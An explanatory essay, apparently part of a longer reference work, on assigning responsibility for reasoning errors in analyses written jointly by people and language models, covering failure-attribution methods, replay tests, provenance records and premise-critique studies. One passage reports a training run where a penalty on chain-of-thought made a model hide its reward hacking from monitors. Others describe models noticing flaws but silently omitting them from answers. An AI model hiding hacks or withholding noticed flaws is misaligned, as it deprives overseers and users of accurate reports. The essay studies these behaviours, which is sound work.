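# Who is responsible for errors in reasoning written jointly by people and AI

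## What does it mean to be responsible for an error in a co-written analysis?

A co-written analysis is reasoning that a person and a large language model produce together. A person writes the prompt, the model drafts, and a person edits and signs the draft. Research reports, journal papers and medical notes are now often written this way. When one of them is wrong, readers want to know who is responsible. Being responsible can mean having caused the error, having been able to stop it, or having to answer for it. It helps to consider these separately because they often apply to different contributors.

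### From the prompt to the signature

Theories of writing have long described composition as a loop of planning, writing and reviewing. Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025), in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, argue that a person using a language model instead plans, delegates and reviews, and becomes an "editorial decision maker". They see a drawback in this, because people work out much of what they think while they compose. Someone who delegates the composing reviews the argument without having worked through its steps.

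The prompt writer controls the question, the background statements and the choice of files, and may also know things that no file contains, such as how a colleague collected the data. But the prompt writer does not control everything that reaches the model. According to *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, an answer draws on what the model learned in training, the material in the conversation and whatever the model looks up. Products also insert their own material, such as notes from earlier sessions, before the user's first message.

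The model writes the draft, makes the inferences in it and, where it has the tools, chooses which files to open. It works only from its training and its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text that a model can reference when generating a response. Something two colleagues said in a corridor doesn't affect the draft unless somebody types it in. In a long session, when the window is nearly full, the application has the model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary, which Anthropic notes may drop details. A qualification from an early message can then disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

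The editor, the person who revises the draft and approves the final text, can cut, rewrite or reject anything in it. Editors can read the draft, and usually the prompt and the files, but they can see much less of how the model reached its conclusion. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, the readable reasoning that developers can get alongside an answer is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. Recent Claude models omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it. An editor who wants to know whether the model compared two files may therefore have to compare them again. This also makes a sentence from the model about what it did not check very useful to the editor.

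Approving a draft is a separate act from editing it, even when one person does both, because approval is what allows other people to rely on the text. A reviewer, who checks the text for errors but is not its editor, may come in before or after approval and often sees only the finished text.

### The test-set example

In an invented case, a researcher wants to know whether a change in training made an AI system give fewer false answers. The researcher has the system's results on one set of test questions from before the change and on another set from after it. The researcher gives both files to a drafting model and writes in the prompt that the two sets are comparable, but the files show that the second set is easier. The model writes in its draft that the training change lowered the rate of false answers from 30% to 18%, and adds a caveat that it did not check the difficulty of the two sets.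 The editor deletes the caveat and signs the draft.

An example shows how much the caveat matters. Suppose the system answers 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard questions falsely, and the training change had no effect. If half the questions in the first set are hard, the system answers 30% of that set falsely. If only a fifth of the questions in the second set are hard, it answers 18% of that set falsely. The rate would then fall by twelve points only because the second set had a smaller share of hard questions.

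People who build such tests know the general problem. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that plain accuracy treats all questions equally, whereas item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing, accounts for each question's difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a whole test set as a distribution of difficulties, which makes it possible to define mismatch formally.

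Nobody in the example knows whether the training change worked. The error in the signed report is the claim that these two numbers show it did, and that would still be an error if a better experiment later found a real improvement.

### Introduced and missed errors

An introduced error is one that a contributor puts into the text. A missed error is one already in the text that an editor or reviewer lets through. The second term has a close precedent in research on editing machine translation. *Analysing Post-Editing Performance* (De Almeida and O'Brien, 2010) sorts translators' handling of machine output into essential changes, preferential changes and "essential changes not implemented", which are missed errors. None of these categories singles out an edit that makes a sound passage wrong. Co-written analyses need that category too, because editors can introduce errors as well as miss them.

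In the test-set example every contributor put something into the signed report, and every contributor had a chance to stop the error.

| Contributor | What the contributor did to the text | How the contributor could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Stated that the test sets were comparable | Compare the files before writing the prompt |
| Drafting model | Credited the training change with the fall | Compare the files, or report the two rates without a cause |
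| Editor | Deleted the caveat about difficulty | Keep the caveat, or follow it up in the files |

The editor missed one error, the unsupported conclusion already in the draft, and introduced another by deleting the caveat. The draft was already flawed because it credited the training change but included a caveat that the step needed to support that claim had been skipped. Still, the caveat gave careful readers of the draft a warning that is missing from the signed report.

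### Cause, blame and accountability

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many things "responsible" can mean. Johnson retells it in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of those aboard. He said the winter storms were responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, and a court held him responsible for his negligence. These statements are about a role, a cause, a mental capacity and a liability, and any of them could be true while another is false. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues adapt Hart's scheme to cases where one of the actors is an AI system.

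A contributor is causally responsible for an outcome to the extent that their action made the difference to it. Under the threshold Porter and colleagues set, an action is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. If the outcome is a signed report that credits the training change without reservation, then the model's conclusion, the deletion and the signature are all causes, because together they suffice to produce it and without any one of them the set no longer would. The researcher's sentence about comparable test sets is harder to classify. Without it, the model might have compared the files, or it might have drawn the same conclusion anyway. This can't be determined from the signed text, though a replay test, which runs the work again with one element changed, may help. The threshold also determines only whether an action is a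 cause, while formal measures of responsibility are meant to capture the degree.

People can cause harm without deserving blame. In one of Johnson's cases, a driver has a heart attack, fails to stop at a stop sign and causes an accident. In a similar case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that nobody had reason to expect. The driver lacked control, and the person who flipped the switch lacked knowledge. Porter and colleagues require both for blame. The person must have been a cause of the harm, had a practical choice, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or a standard of care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists much the same conditions and adds that computers complicate each of them, since users see only part of what the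 machine does.

People can also be blamed when they made no difference to the outcome. Suppose an editor signs a draft without reading it, and the draft contains an error caused by a broken instrument, which no amount of reading would have exposed. Colleagues may still fairly criticise the editor for signing the draft unread. Under the conditions just given, they are criticising the editor's neglect, not the faulty result.

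Accountability is the duty to explain an error, correct it and bear its consequences, whoever caused it. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Johnson gives the example of strict liability, under which a company must pay for the harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" more narrowly, to mean that a person deserves resentment or punishment, which is blame in the sense used above. Ye's usage in *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) is closer to the definition here, because it includes explaining an error and revising the decision that rested on it.

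Ye worries about "unowned judgment", a claim or decision that AI has shaped and that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind. A peer reviewer produces one by submitting a model's objections without being able to defend them, but not by submitting the same objections after assessing them independently and agreeing with them. A record of who wrote what would look the same in both cases, so Ye concludes that such records can help people decide who is accountable but are not enough on their own.

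Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but can bear neither blame nor legal liability. They write that no legal system recognises AI systems as persons, and that such systems cannot choose to act differently. The second reason is a philosophical position that others may dispute, but the prevailing view is that AI systems cannot be blamed. If that is right, a model can help cause an error without bearing any of the blame for it.

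It would be a mistake to assign that share to the editor automatically. The nearest human often gets the blame when a much larger system fails, a pattern called the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that takes the impact. Whether this is happening in a given case depends on what the person could see and do. In the test-set example, the editor could see the caveat, had access to the files, and was not forced to delete the caveat. If the software had instead dropped it while summarising a long session, before the editor saw the draft, the signed report would be identical, but the editor would deserve far less blame. How much blame the researcher deserves depends on whether the researcher had looked at the files before vouching for them, which the example leaves open.

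### Factual slips and reasoning errors

A reasoning error lies in the relation between statements, whereas a factual slip is a statement that is false by itself, such as a citation of an article that does not exist. The clearest kind of reasoning error is a final inference that the preceding analysis does not support. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes this category in its classification of the mistakes models make in data analysis. The other two kinds that matter here are hidden assumptions and dropped qualifications.

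Looking up a source can expose a false citation, but it gives little protection against a hidden assumption. *Missci* (2024) analyses false claims about scientific publications as arguments with one accurate premise, taken from the publication, and at least one fallacious premise that leads to the wrong conclusion. In an example from *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024), a study shows an effect in cell cultures and somebody claims that the treatment works in humans. Whoever checks the source will find the study and the effect, and may be reassured. The test-set example has the same form. A fact-checker who recomputes the two rates from the files will get 30% and 18%, but the unstated premise that the two sets are equally hard is false.

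The premise about comparability began as an ordinary factual mistake stated in the researcher's prompt. The signed report's argument depends on that premise but doesn't state it, so someone who reads only the report won't find a false sentence to check.

A dropped qualification is even harder to notice, because it is no longer on the page. Rudkin (2026), in *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, argues that words like "may" or "suggests" can define a claim, so that removing them changes what the author asserts. Rudkin would let concision decide between two equally accurate wordings, but would not remove a qualification that the claim requires. This is a proposal about how to revise, without evidence that it improves papers, and editors can fairly reply that many hedges in drafts carry no information and that cutting them is part of the job. That reply does not cover the deleted caveat,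 because although "may" can be a matter of tone, a statement that nobody checked the difficulty of the test sets describes the evidence. Rudkin tests a sentence by asking "what exact evidence licences this wording?" The files support the claim that the rate was lower on the second set, but not the claim that the training change lowered it.

Reasoning errors are also harder to locate. A false citation appears at one point in the text, and anyone with the saved versions can look for the first one that contains it. The error in the test-set example has no such point, because several repairs would have removed it. The researcher could have left out the assurance about the test sets. The model could have compared their difficulty, or given the two rates without naming a cause. The editor could have kept the caveat and softened the conclusion to match, or asked for a new run of both versions of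 the system on the same questions. Which contributor is at fault depends on which repair should have been made. Saved versions show who wrote or removed which words, but choosing among the repairs requires either judging what each contributor ought to have done or rerunning the work with one of the repairs in place.

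## How can an error be traced to the prompt, the model or the editor?

Developers of AI agents also have to choose which mistake to fix. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, often with tools and often in a team with other agents. When a team returns a wrong answer, its log may contain several mistakes. Some of the developers' methods also apply to a co-written analysis if one treats the researcher, the drafting model and the editor as agents who take turns. Applying them to human editors is an extension, because the studies behind these methods tested only software.

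### The earliest mistake that mattered

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, describe a run as a sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), with exactly one agent acting at each step. The outcome Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. To examine a mistake at step t, they replace the action a_t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps and adjust the later ones. If Z changes from 1 to 0, the mistake is a decisive error. If several mistakes in a run pass this test, they choose the earliest.

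The steps in the test-set example are the prompt, the draft, the deletion of the caveat and the approval. The failure is the signed report's claim that the training change caused the fall in false answers. The prompt contains a decisive error, because the model would presumably not have made that claim if the researcher had written that the second test set was easier. The draft contains one too, because the model could have compared the files, and so does the approval, because the editor could have compared them before signing. The deletion was not decisive, because keeping the caveat would have left the unsupported conclusion in the report with a warning beside it. The rule traces the failure to the prompt because it came first.

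Choosing the earliest error is a convention. It suits developers because an early repair keeps bad material out of all the later steps, but the test only shows that any of three repairs would have worked. Later methods break ties in other ways. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose having a model compare how directly each candidate explains the failure. In one of their examples, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent overlooks a film in the table at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. They attribute the failure to step 16, because the right information was available there and the agent misread it.

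The definition is also unclear about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the first mistake decisive in almost any failed run, because the adjustment would also repair any later mistakes. They probably don't intend that, since they note that some mistakes do not lead to failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) corrects only the one step and lets the rest of the run continue from there. The difference matters if the drafting model would have credited the training change even after a correct prompt. On this second version, the run would still fail, so the prompt would not be decisive.

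### The last chance to recover

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. They treat a mistake as recoverable as long as somebody later in the process is supposed to catch it. In their example, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier meant to detect such errors lets it through. They attribute the failure to the verifier.

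In a co-written analysis, the editor has that job. The editor could have corrected the researcher's false statement and the model's conclusion after comparing the files, and could have restored the deleted caveat at any time before signing. This rule therefore traces the error to the editor's approval, although the events are the same. If the same person wrote the prompt and edited the draft, both rules trace the error to that person, but one traces it to the assurance about the test sets and the other to the decision to sign.

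Zhang and colleagues look for the first step at which a correction would have worked, whereas Chen and colleagues look for the last step at which someone was supposed to correct the error. The second rule depends on assigned roles as well as causes. If a journal assigns a reviewer to check the report after the editor approves it, the decisive step moves from the editor to the reviewer, even though the editor did the same work. That may make sense for a developer, who can catch many kinds of error at once by improving the verifier. But it is a poor basis for deciding who should answer for the error, because adding a checker would make everyone before the checker look less involved.

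### Running the work again with one change

Both definitions depend on a claim about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, and a replay test can check such a claim. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) uses replays in a system that retrains a food-delivery company's customer-service model on its own failures. When a conversation goes wrong, the cause may be the model, the written policy or prompt it received, a faulty tool, the automated judge that flagged the conversation, or a technical fault such as a timeout. The system should retrain the model only on failures the model caused. Otherwise the model might learn to work around a broken tool that somebody ought to repair.

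The system uses a separate AI model to attribute each failure to a cause. It first collects the evidence, including the full conversation, the tool results, the policy, prompt and tool definitions that the original model had, and any recent changes to them. A policy change shortly before a failure does not prove that the policy was at fault. Where feasible, the system then replays the case, varying the model, instructions and tools independently. If it can't isolate the cause, it labels the case as having multiple or unknown causes. Before a case goes into training, the system also reruns the original model on the exact input to see whether the mistake recurs.

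When a case contains several mistakes, Jiang and colleagues look for the first defective decision. If it belongs to a tool or another component upstream of the model, they send the case there for repair, even if the model made mistakes later. They reason that the model was by then working from corrupted information. Following this rule strictly in the test-set example would mean fixing the prompt and leaving the model alone. But the drafting model also had accurate files, so the reason applies only in part. Whether a model is at fault for accepting a false premise is a separate question.

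To run a replay test on a co-written analysis, an investigator needs the model version, the settings and a saved copy of everything the model received, including files and any text the product inserted. Before generating new drafts, the investigator decides what will count as a flawed one. The first batch uses the original prompt unchanged to show how often the error appears. In the next batch, the investigator changes one element, such as the statement about the test sets, and keeps everything else the same. The investigator restores that element before testing another, such as the model, so that the effects of the two changes can be separated.

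### What the counts can show

Suppose replays of the test-set example produce these invented counts. A draft is flawed if it credits the training change with the fall in false answers. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, a range of underlying error rates reasonably compatible with the count.

| Model | Statement about the test sets | Flawed drafts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
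| Original | False: the sets are comparable | 17 of 20 | 64–95% |
| Original | True: the second set is easier | 3 of 20 | 5–36% |
| Another model | False: the sets are comparable | 8 of 20 | 22–61% |

Replacing the false statement with a true one cut the number of flawed drafts from 17 to 3, which is strong evidence that the statement made a difference. If the original model gets 15% of drafts wrong with the true statement, then at most 3 of the 17 flawed drafts would have been flawed anyway. The other 14 or more would have been sound if the researcher had described the test sets correctly. A correct description would therefore have had at least an 82% chance of preventing the error in the draft the editor received, provided that the counts reflect the true rates.

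The choice of model also mattered, because the other model produced only 8 flawed drafts from the same false statement. In the three flawed drafts in the second row, the original model credited the training change even when given a correct description. An investigator who had to name a single cause would probably name the prompt, but "multiple causes" is more accurate. The counts alone aren't enough to decide how to divide responsibility between them.

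Two more batches would make the result easier to interpret. The first would give the other model the true statement. If 8 of its drafts were still flawed, the false statement would have made no apparent difference to that model. If none were flawed, the false statement would account for all of its flawed drafts. The second batch would give the original model a prompt with no statement about whether the sets are comparable. This would separate the two effects of the true statement, which removes a false assurance and adds a warning. Suppose 12 of 20 drafts were flawed without any statement. The false assurance would then explain only the rise from 12 to 17, while the warning would explain the larger fall from 12 to 3. The researcher would have contributed more to the errors by not mentioning the difference in difficulty than by saying the sets were comparable.

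Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single rerun can mislead. In the first row, 3 of 20 drafts were sound despite the false statement, so someone who corrected the statement, ran the prompt once and got a sound draft could not rule out luck. A single rerun with the true statement could also produce a flawed draft, which would make the false statement look harmless. Twenty runs are enough here because the effect is so large. To distinguish an error rate of 40% from one of 30% by the usual statistical standards, an investigator would need about 350 runs of each prompt. Liao and colleagues consider this expense a drawback of methods that depend on repeated runs.

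### Why an edit is harder to replay

The counts above are of drafts, not signed reports, because each new draft would need a new edit. The editor who signed the report can't provide twenty new edits, because that editor now knows what was wrong and would look for it. It is easy to restore the deleted caveat and see how the report would have read, but this doesn't show whether an editor who kept the caveat would have gone on to compare the files and withdraw the conclusion.

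A research group could instead give the same draft to other editors who haven't heard about the error, and count how many delete the caveat and how many open the files. If nearly all delete it, this editor behaved as most editors would, which affects how much blame is fair. But the experiment would not show why this editor deleted it. An editor may do so because they take the researcher's word that the sets are comparable, or because they need to meet a word limit.

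Hindsight is another difficulty, because it is easy to judge an editor by what people learned afterwards. Jiang and colleagues guard against this when they write corrected answers for their model. In one example, a tool reports only that a courier has not picked up an order, and the model tells the customer that the food is still being prepared. The corrected answer may drop this unsupported claim, but it may not include the order's real status if the system learned it only later. The same standard works for an editor. In the test-set example, it is fair to expect the editor to have compared the two files, since the editor had them, but not to have known the result of an experiment that somebody ran a month later.

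### How well people and models find the decisive step

Most investigators read the log instead of re-running the work. To measure how difficult this is, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, Who&When, from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled 184 failures with the responsible agent and the decisive step. They divided the logs among themselves, marked the labels they were unsure of, discussed those until all three agreed, and then checked one another's work. They sometimes had to revisit websites to find out whether an agent had overlooked information or the information had never been there.

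The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They also did not re-run the systems, so their labels are judgements about what a correction would have achieved. When a language model's answer differs from a label, the label may therefore be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then tested language models on the same logs. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Those scores are now outdated. In October 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Deng and colleagues published a method that first maps which steps used the results of which earlier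 steps.

| Study | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, five newer models | Who&When, short logs | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, five newer models | Who&When, long logs | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Deng and colleagues, best results | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, best results | Who&When Pro, text cases | 85.4% | 80.3% |

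The rows are not strictly comparable because the studies used different models and different selections of logs. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The percentages for long logs are all multiples of 1/28, so that part of the test probably contained only 28 failures, and one more correct answer would raise a score by 3.6 points. Even so, recent models clearly find the decisive step much more often than the 2025 models did, though they still miss it in about half of the short logs and most of the long ones.

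The high scores in the last row come from Who&When Pro, a newer dataset of logs with deliberately inserted errors. Simple prompting, in which a model reads the whole log at once, found the right step in about 70% of these cases, compared with 15–18% on the original dataset. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Their location is also more certain, so some of the apparent failures on the original dataset may be disputes about its labels. The lower scores are still the better guide to co-written analysis, because errors there are more like the natural ones.

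Many of the Who&When logs also record what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of the cases a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from such a log. Their own benchmark of 220 failures therefore includes the inputs. On these failures, a model that could search the full record found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs, accuracy for the step fell to 19%. In a co-written analysis, the prompt is the most important of these inputs, because the researcher may have vouched for something there that the signed report does not repeat.

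Chen and colleagues also let the model re-run the system from the steps it had flagged as possible causes. This raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% for identifying the faulty step and from 65.9% to 66.7% for identifying the responsible agent. The gain was small, perhaps because the model used replays to check steps it had already picked from the log, so they were unlikely to reveal a cause it had missed. A co-written analysis usually has fewer steps than these logs, so an investigator may be able to test every step.

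### What a record of the writing can show

A provenance record stores the prompts, drafts and edits behind a text. *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023) presents HaLLMark, a writing tool that keeps the writer's prompts and the model's responses and highlights the model's influence on the text. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) describes HaLLMark's timeline as separating the person's own writing from their prompts and from the AI responses they incorporated. DraftMarks, a newer tool cited in *IRIS* (2026), a paper on document histories, displays traces of the writing process as interactive marks that imitate physical ones.

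In the test-set example, a record like HaLLMark's would show that the researcher's prompt contained the assurance, that the draft contained the caveat and that the editor removed the caveat before signing. Without a record, an investigator would have to rely on people's memories of who wrote what, which may be wrong. The record would also supply the exact prompt for a replay test.

But a record of changes to a text contains only what people and models did to it. Nobody compared the difficulty of the two test sets, and the timeline has no entry for that omission. Nor would the record show whether the editor considered the caveat and rejected it or deleted a whole paragraph without reading to the end. Chen and colleagues' benchmark also stores the model's use of tools. Such a log could show that the drafting model never opened the second file, but if the model opened both files, the log would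 not prove that it compared them.

The wording of a sentence and its reasoning can also come from different sources. If the editor rewrites the model's conclusion, the wording is the editor's, but the reasoning came from the model. Highlighting the model's influence helps, but it does not identify which step in the argument the model supplied. *The HaLLMark Effect* leaves non-repudiation (proof of origin that a contributor can't later deny) to future research.

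The evidence for these tools is more about the experience of writing than about tracing errors. Thirteen creative writers who used HaLLMark to write a short story or a non-fiction article valued seeing the AI's influence on their work, but the study did not test whether anyone could use the record to find a reasoning error. Writers may also be reluctant to keep records that others can inspect. *Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) cites research in which readers often reacted badly when they learned that a writer had used AI, and warns that tools designed for auditing may invite undue scrutiny. A writer who fears such scrutiny can prompt a model in another window and copy the answer by hand, which would make the record misleading.

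### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can be useful but incomplete evidence of what caused an error. For example, the drafting model might have written that it was treating the sets as comparable because the researcher said they were. But a model's written reasoning can omit things that affected its answer, and training can make these omissions more common.

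Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how this happened by accident at Google. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

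By the end, the model's reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. An admission therefore remained informative, but the absence of one was weaker evidence than before that the model had done nothing wrong. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* reports that training made the reasoning harder to monitor in some earlier studies but left it legible in others. An editor normally can't know which applies to the model that wrote the draft.

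A model's internal activations may also contain information that its output leaves out. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of small open models as they read failure logs. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the largest they probed, a probe identified the failing step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompting method. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was not. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's explanation of a failure includes all the useful information the model could provide.

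If the researcher's assurance appears in the drafting model's reasoning, an investigator has good reason to start the replays by removing that sentence from the prompt. This replay is worth running even if the assurance doesn't appear there, because it may still have affected the draft.

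## When the prompt contains the mistake, is the model also at fault?

A replay test can show that a false sentence in the prompt made a flawed draft more likely, but not whether the model should have caught the mistake, which depends on the material it had. On the prevailing view that AI systems can't be blamed, calling a model "at fault" means only that its draft was worse than what a competent assistant could have written from the same material.

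### Three kinds of mistake in a prompt

A prompt can contain a false premise, omit a requirement or include a leading question. The researcher's prompt in the test-set example contains a false premise, but small changes would replace that with either of the other two problems.

| Mistake | Version of the researcher's prompt | What a competent assistant could notice |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | "The two test sets are comparable." | The files show that the second set is easier |
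| Missing requirement | "Compare the rates of false answers in these files." | The result depends on whether one allows for difficulty |
| Leading question | "Why did the training change reduce false answers?" | The question assumes a cause that the files don't establish |

An assistant can catch a false premise only if it has, or can look up, something that conflicts with it. If the files had contained only the two rates, the drafting model could have flagged that it was assuming they were comparable, but it could not have detected that the researcher was wrong. To catch a missing requirement, the assistant has to recognize that two reasonable readings of the request lead to different conclusions. A leading question is easier to catch in principle, because the assumption is in the wording.

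### Noticing a false premise without reporting it

Researchers call a model's ability to notice and report such flaws premise critique. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) count a response as successful only if it identifies a specific flaw and explains it. They built 1,200 mathematics problems and gave 15 models three versions of each: a sound one, a flawed one, and the flawed one with an instruction to check the premises. The models reported between 4.0% and 40.5% of the flaws without the instruction, and between 53.5% and 77.9% with it. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 4.0% to 74.2%, so it could find most of the flaws but rarely mentioned them unasked.

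In one problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the problem also gives the amount she used as 182 yards. The contradiction comes up several times in the written reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1. Its answer used the 182 yards and gave a total of 364 for Mariah and her grandmother without mentioning the conflict, so the user could not tell from it that anything was wrong. If the fraction was right and the 182 was a typing error, the correct total was 273 yards.

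The models did worst when they had to continue a partial solution that contained an error. Researchers create much the same situation when they paste in half an analysis and ask a model to complete it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tests models on false claims embedded in ordinary writing tasks, and suggests that routine requests may themselves discourage correction.

Newer models do better, but not reliably. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested 16 models on turning questions into database queries. It paired 1,800 flawed questions with the sound originals and varied the instructions.

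| Instructions to the model | Flaws detected | Sound questions judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Write the query | 32% | Not asked |
| The question may contain errors | 67% | 83% |
| The question contains a flaw | 93% | 32% |

Under the plain instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected 49% of the flaws. The apparent success in the last row is misleading because, when a question was sound, the warning of an error was itself a false premise, and the models usually accepted it. Asking a model to check for an error is therefore much safer than telling it that there is one.

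Results also vary a great deal with the kind of flaw. The model-comparison platform Arena reports on BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. The 88 model configurations tested clearly objected to between 2% and 91% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, yet it detected only 26% of the flaws in PremiseSQL under the plain instructions. Arena infers from the gaps between developers that models can be trained to object to nonsense, which weakens the excuse that they can't do it. But a high score on nonsense questions is little evidence that a model would have compared the researcher's two files.

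### Missing requirements

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define underspecification as "the omission of essential requirements in a prompt" that leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. They listed 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products). They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20, and measured how often the models met the stated and unstated requirements.

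When a prompt left out a requirement, models met it 22.6% less often on average. But in 41.1% of cases, they met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did well on unstated format requirements (70.7%) and poorly on conditional ones (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. Allowing for difficulty is also a conditional requirement, because it matters only when the test sets differ.

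When a developer updated the model, its accuracy was also about twice as likely to drop by more than 20% on unstated requirements as on stated ones. A researcher can therefore reuse a prompt that has always worked and get a worse draft because the model changed. Writing everything down doesn't fully solve the problem, because the models followed each stated requirement less reliably as the list grew, with drops of up to 19%. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may handle long lists better.

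Models seldom point out that a request lacks a necessary detail. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave 11 models 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations, together with data about the user and the available items. On average, the models flagged 76.8% of requests that depended on unavailable information, such as a request for a book in large type when the data did not include type size. On average, they flagged only 10.0% of underspecified requests, such as one that omits the detail needed to choose between two products.

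Failure to notice explains only part of that low figure. For seven of the models, Chen, Wu and Chang could also examine the written reasoning. Their counts imply that the reasoning identified the gap in about 41% of the underspecified requests, but in 73% of those cases the answer did not mention it. DeepSeek-R1 did the same with the yarn. The risk of false alarms doesn't seem to justify these omissions, since the models wrongly objected to only 0.55% of sound requests in a separate check.

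A model can reasonably guess when someone asks for a film, because that person may prefer a suggestion to a question and can easily reject a bad one. A guess in an analysis is different, because the reader may never learn that the model made it. Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 failures on database questions and attributed 72.6% to "assumption injection", in which the model adds an unsupported interpretation or value. For example, a user asks for the person with a certain ID number, the database doesn't make clear what "person" refers to, and the model silently takes it to mean an actor. The query runs and returns a result that looks like any other. Even when warned that the question might contain errors, the models detected only 24% of ambiguous questions, compared with at least 92% of contradictions.

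### Leading questions

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of wording by keeping the evidence the same and changing which answer the question named. On multiple-choice questions in law, finance and medicine, nine open models scored 55–62% when the wording was neutral, 70–90% when the question named the right answer and 48–62% when it named a wrong one. A model that just agrees with the question will also score well when the question is right, so the higher scores don't show that the models reasoned better.

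When only the wording of the question pointed to an answer, Mistral 7B scored 88% if that answer was right and 28% if it was wrong. The gap was much smaller for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 67% and 61%. All nine models had to answer immediately, so the results don't show what happens when a model reasons first.

Reasoning may help less than one would hope. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports how accuracy on false claims changes as the query takes the claim more strongly for granted. Qwen 3 32B's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 52.9% with reasoning on, and from 73.2% to 46.5% with it off. Reasoning made the model more accurate throughout but left the decline almost unchanged, at 26 or 27 points. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports that milder cues such as "don't you think" also shift answers, though less than an explicit instruction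 to support a claim does.

An assumption may be harder to catch in a question than in a statement. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests a small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts. The model answered 3 wrongly when the prompt stated the matching falsehood, and 18 when the question presupposed it. If larger models behave similarly, asking why the training change worked could mislead them more than stating that the test sets are comparable. A good answer would say that the rate fell but the files do not show why.

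### Who set the requirement in a long conversation

Over a long conversation, the person's prompts and the model's answers come to depend on each other. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a system for finding out who set each requirement of a goal. It treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a list of separately checkable requirements. A language model breaks each message into small actions, records which ones created, revised or deleted a requirement, and labels each action's influence as direct, implicit or absent. If a model's draft prompts the user to ask for a new section, the user created that requirement directly and the model influenced it implicitly. People who checked samples by hand found the extracted goals, requirements and influences over 90% accurate.

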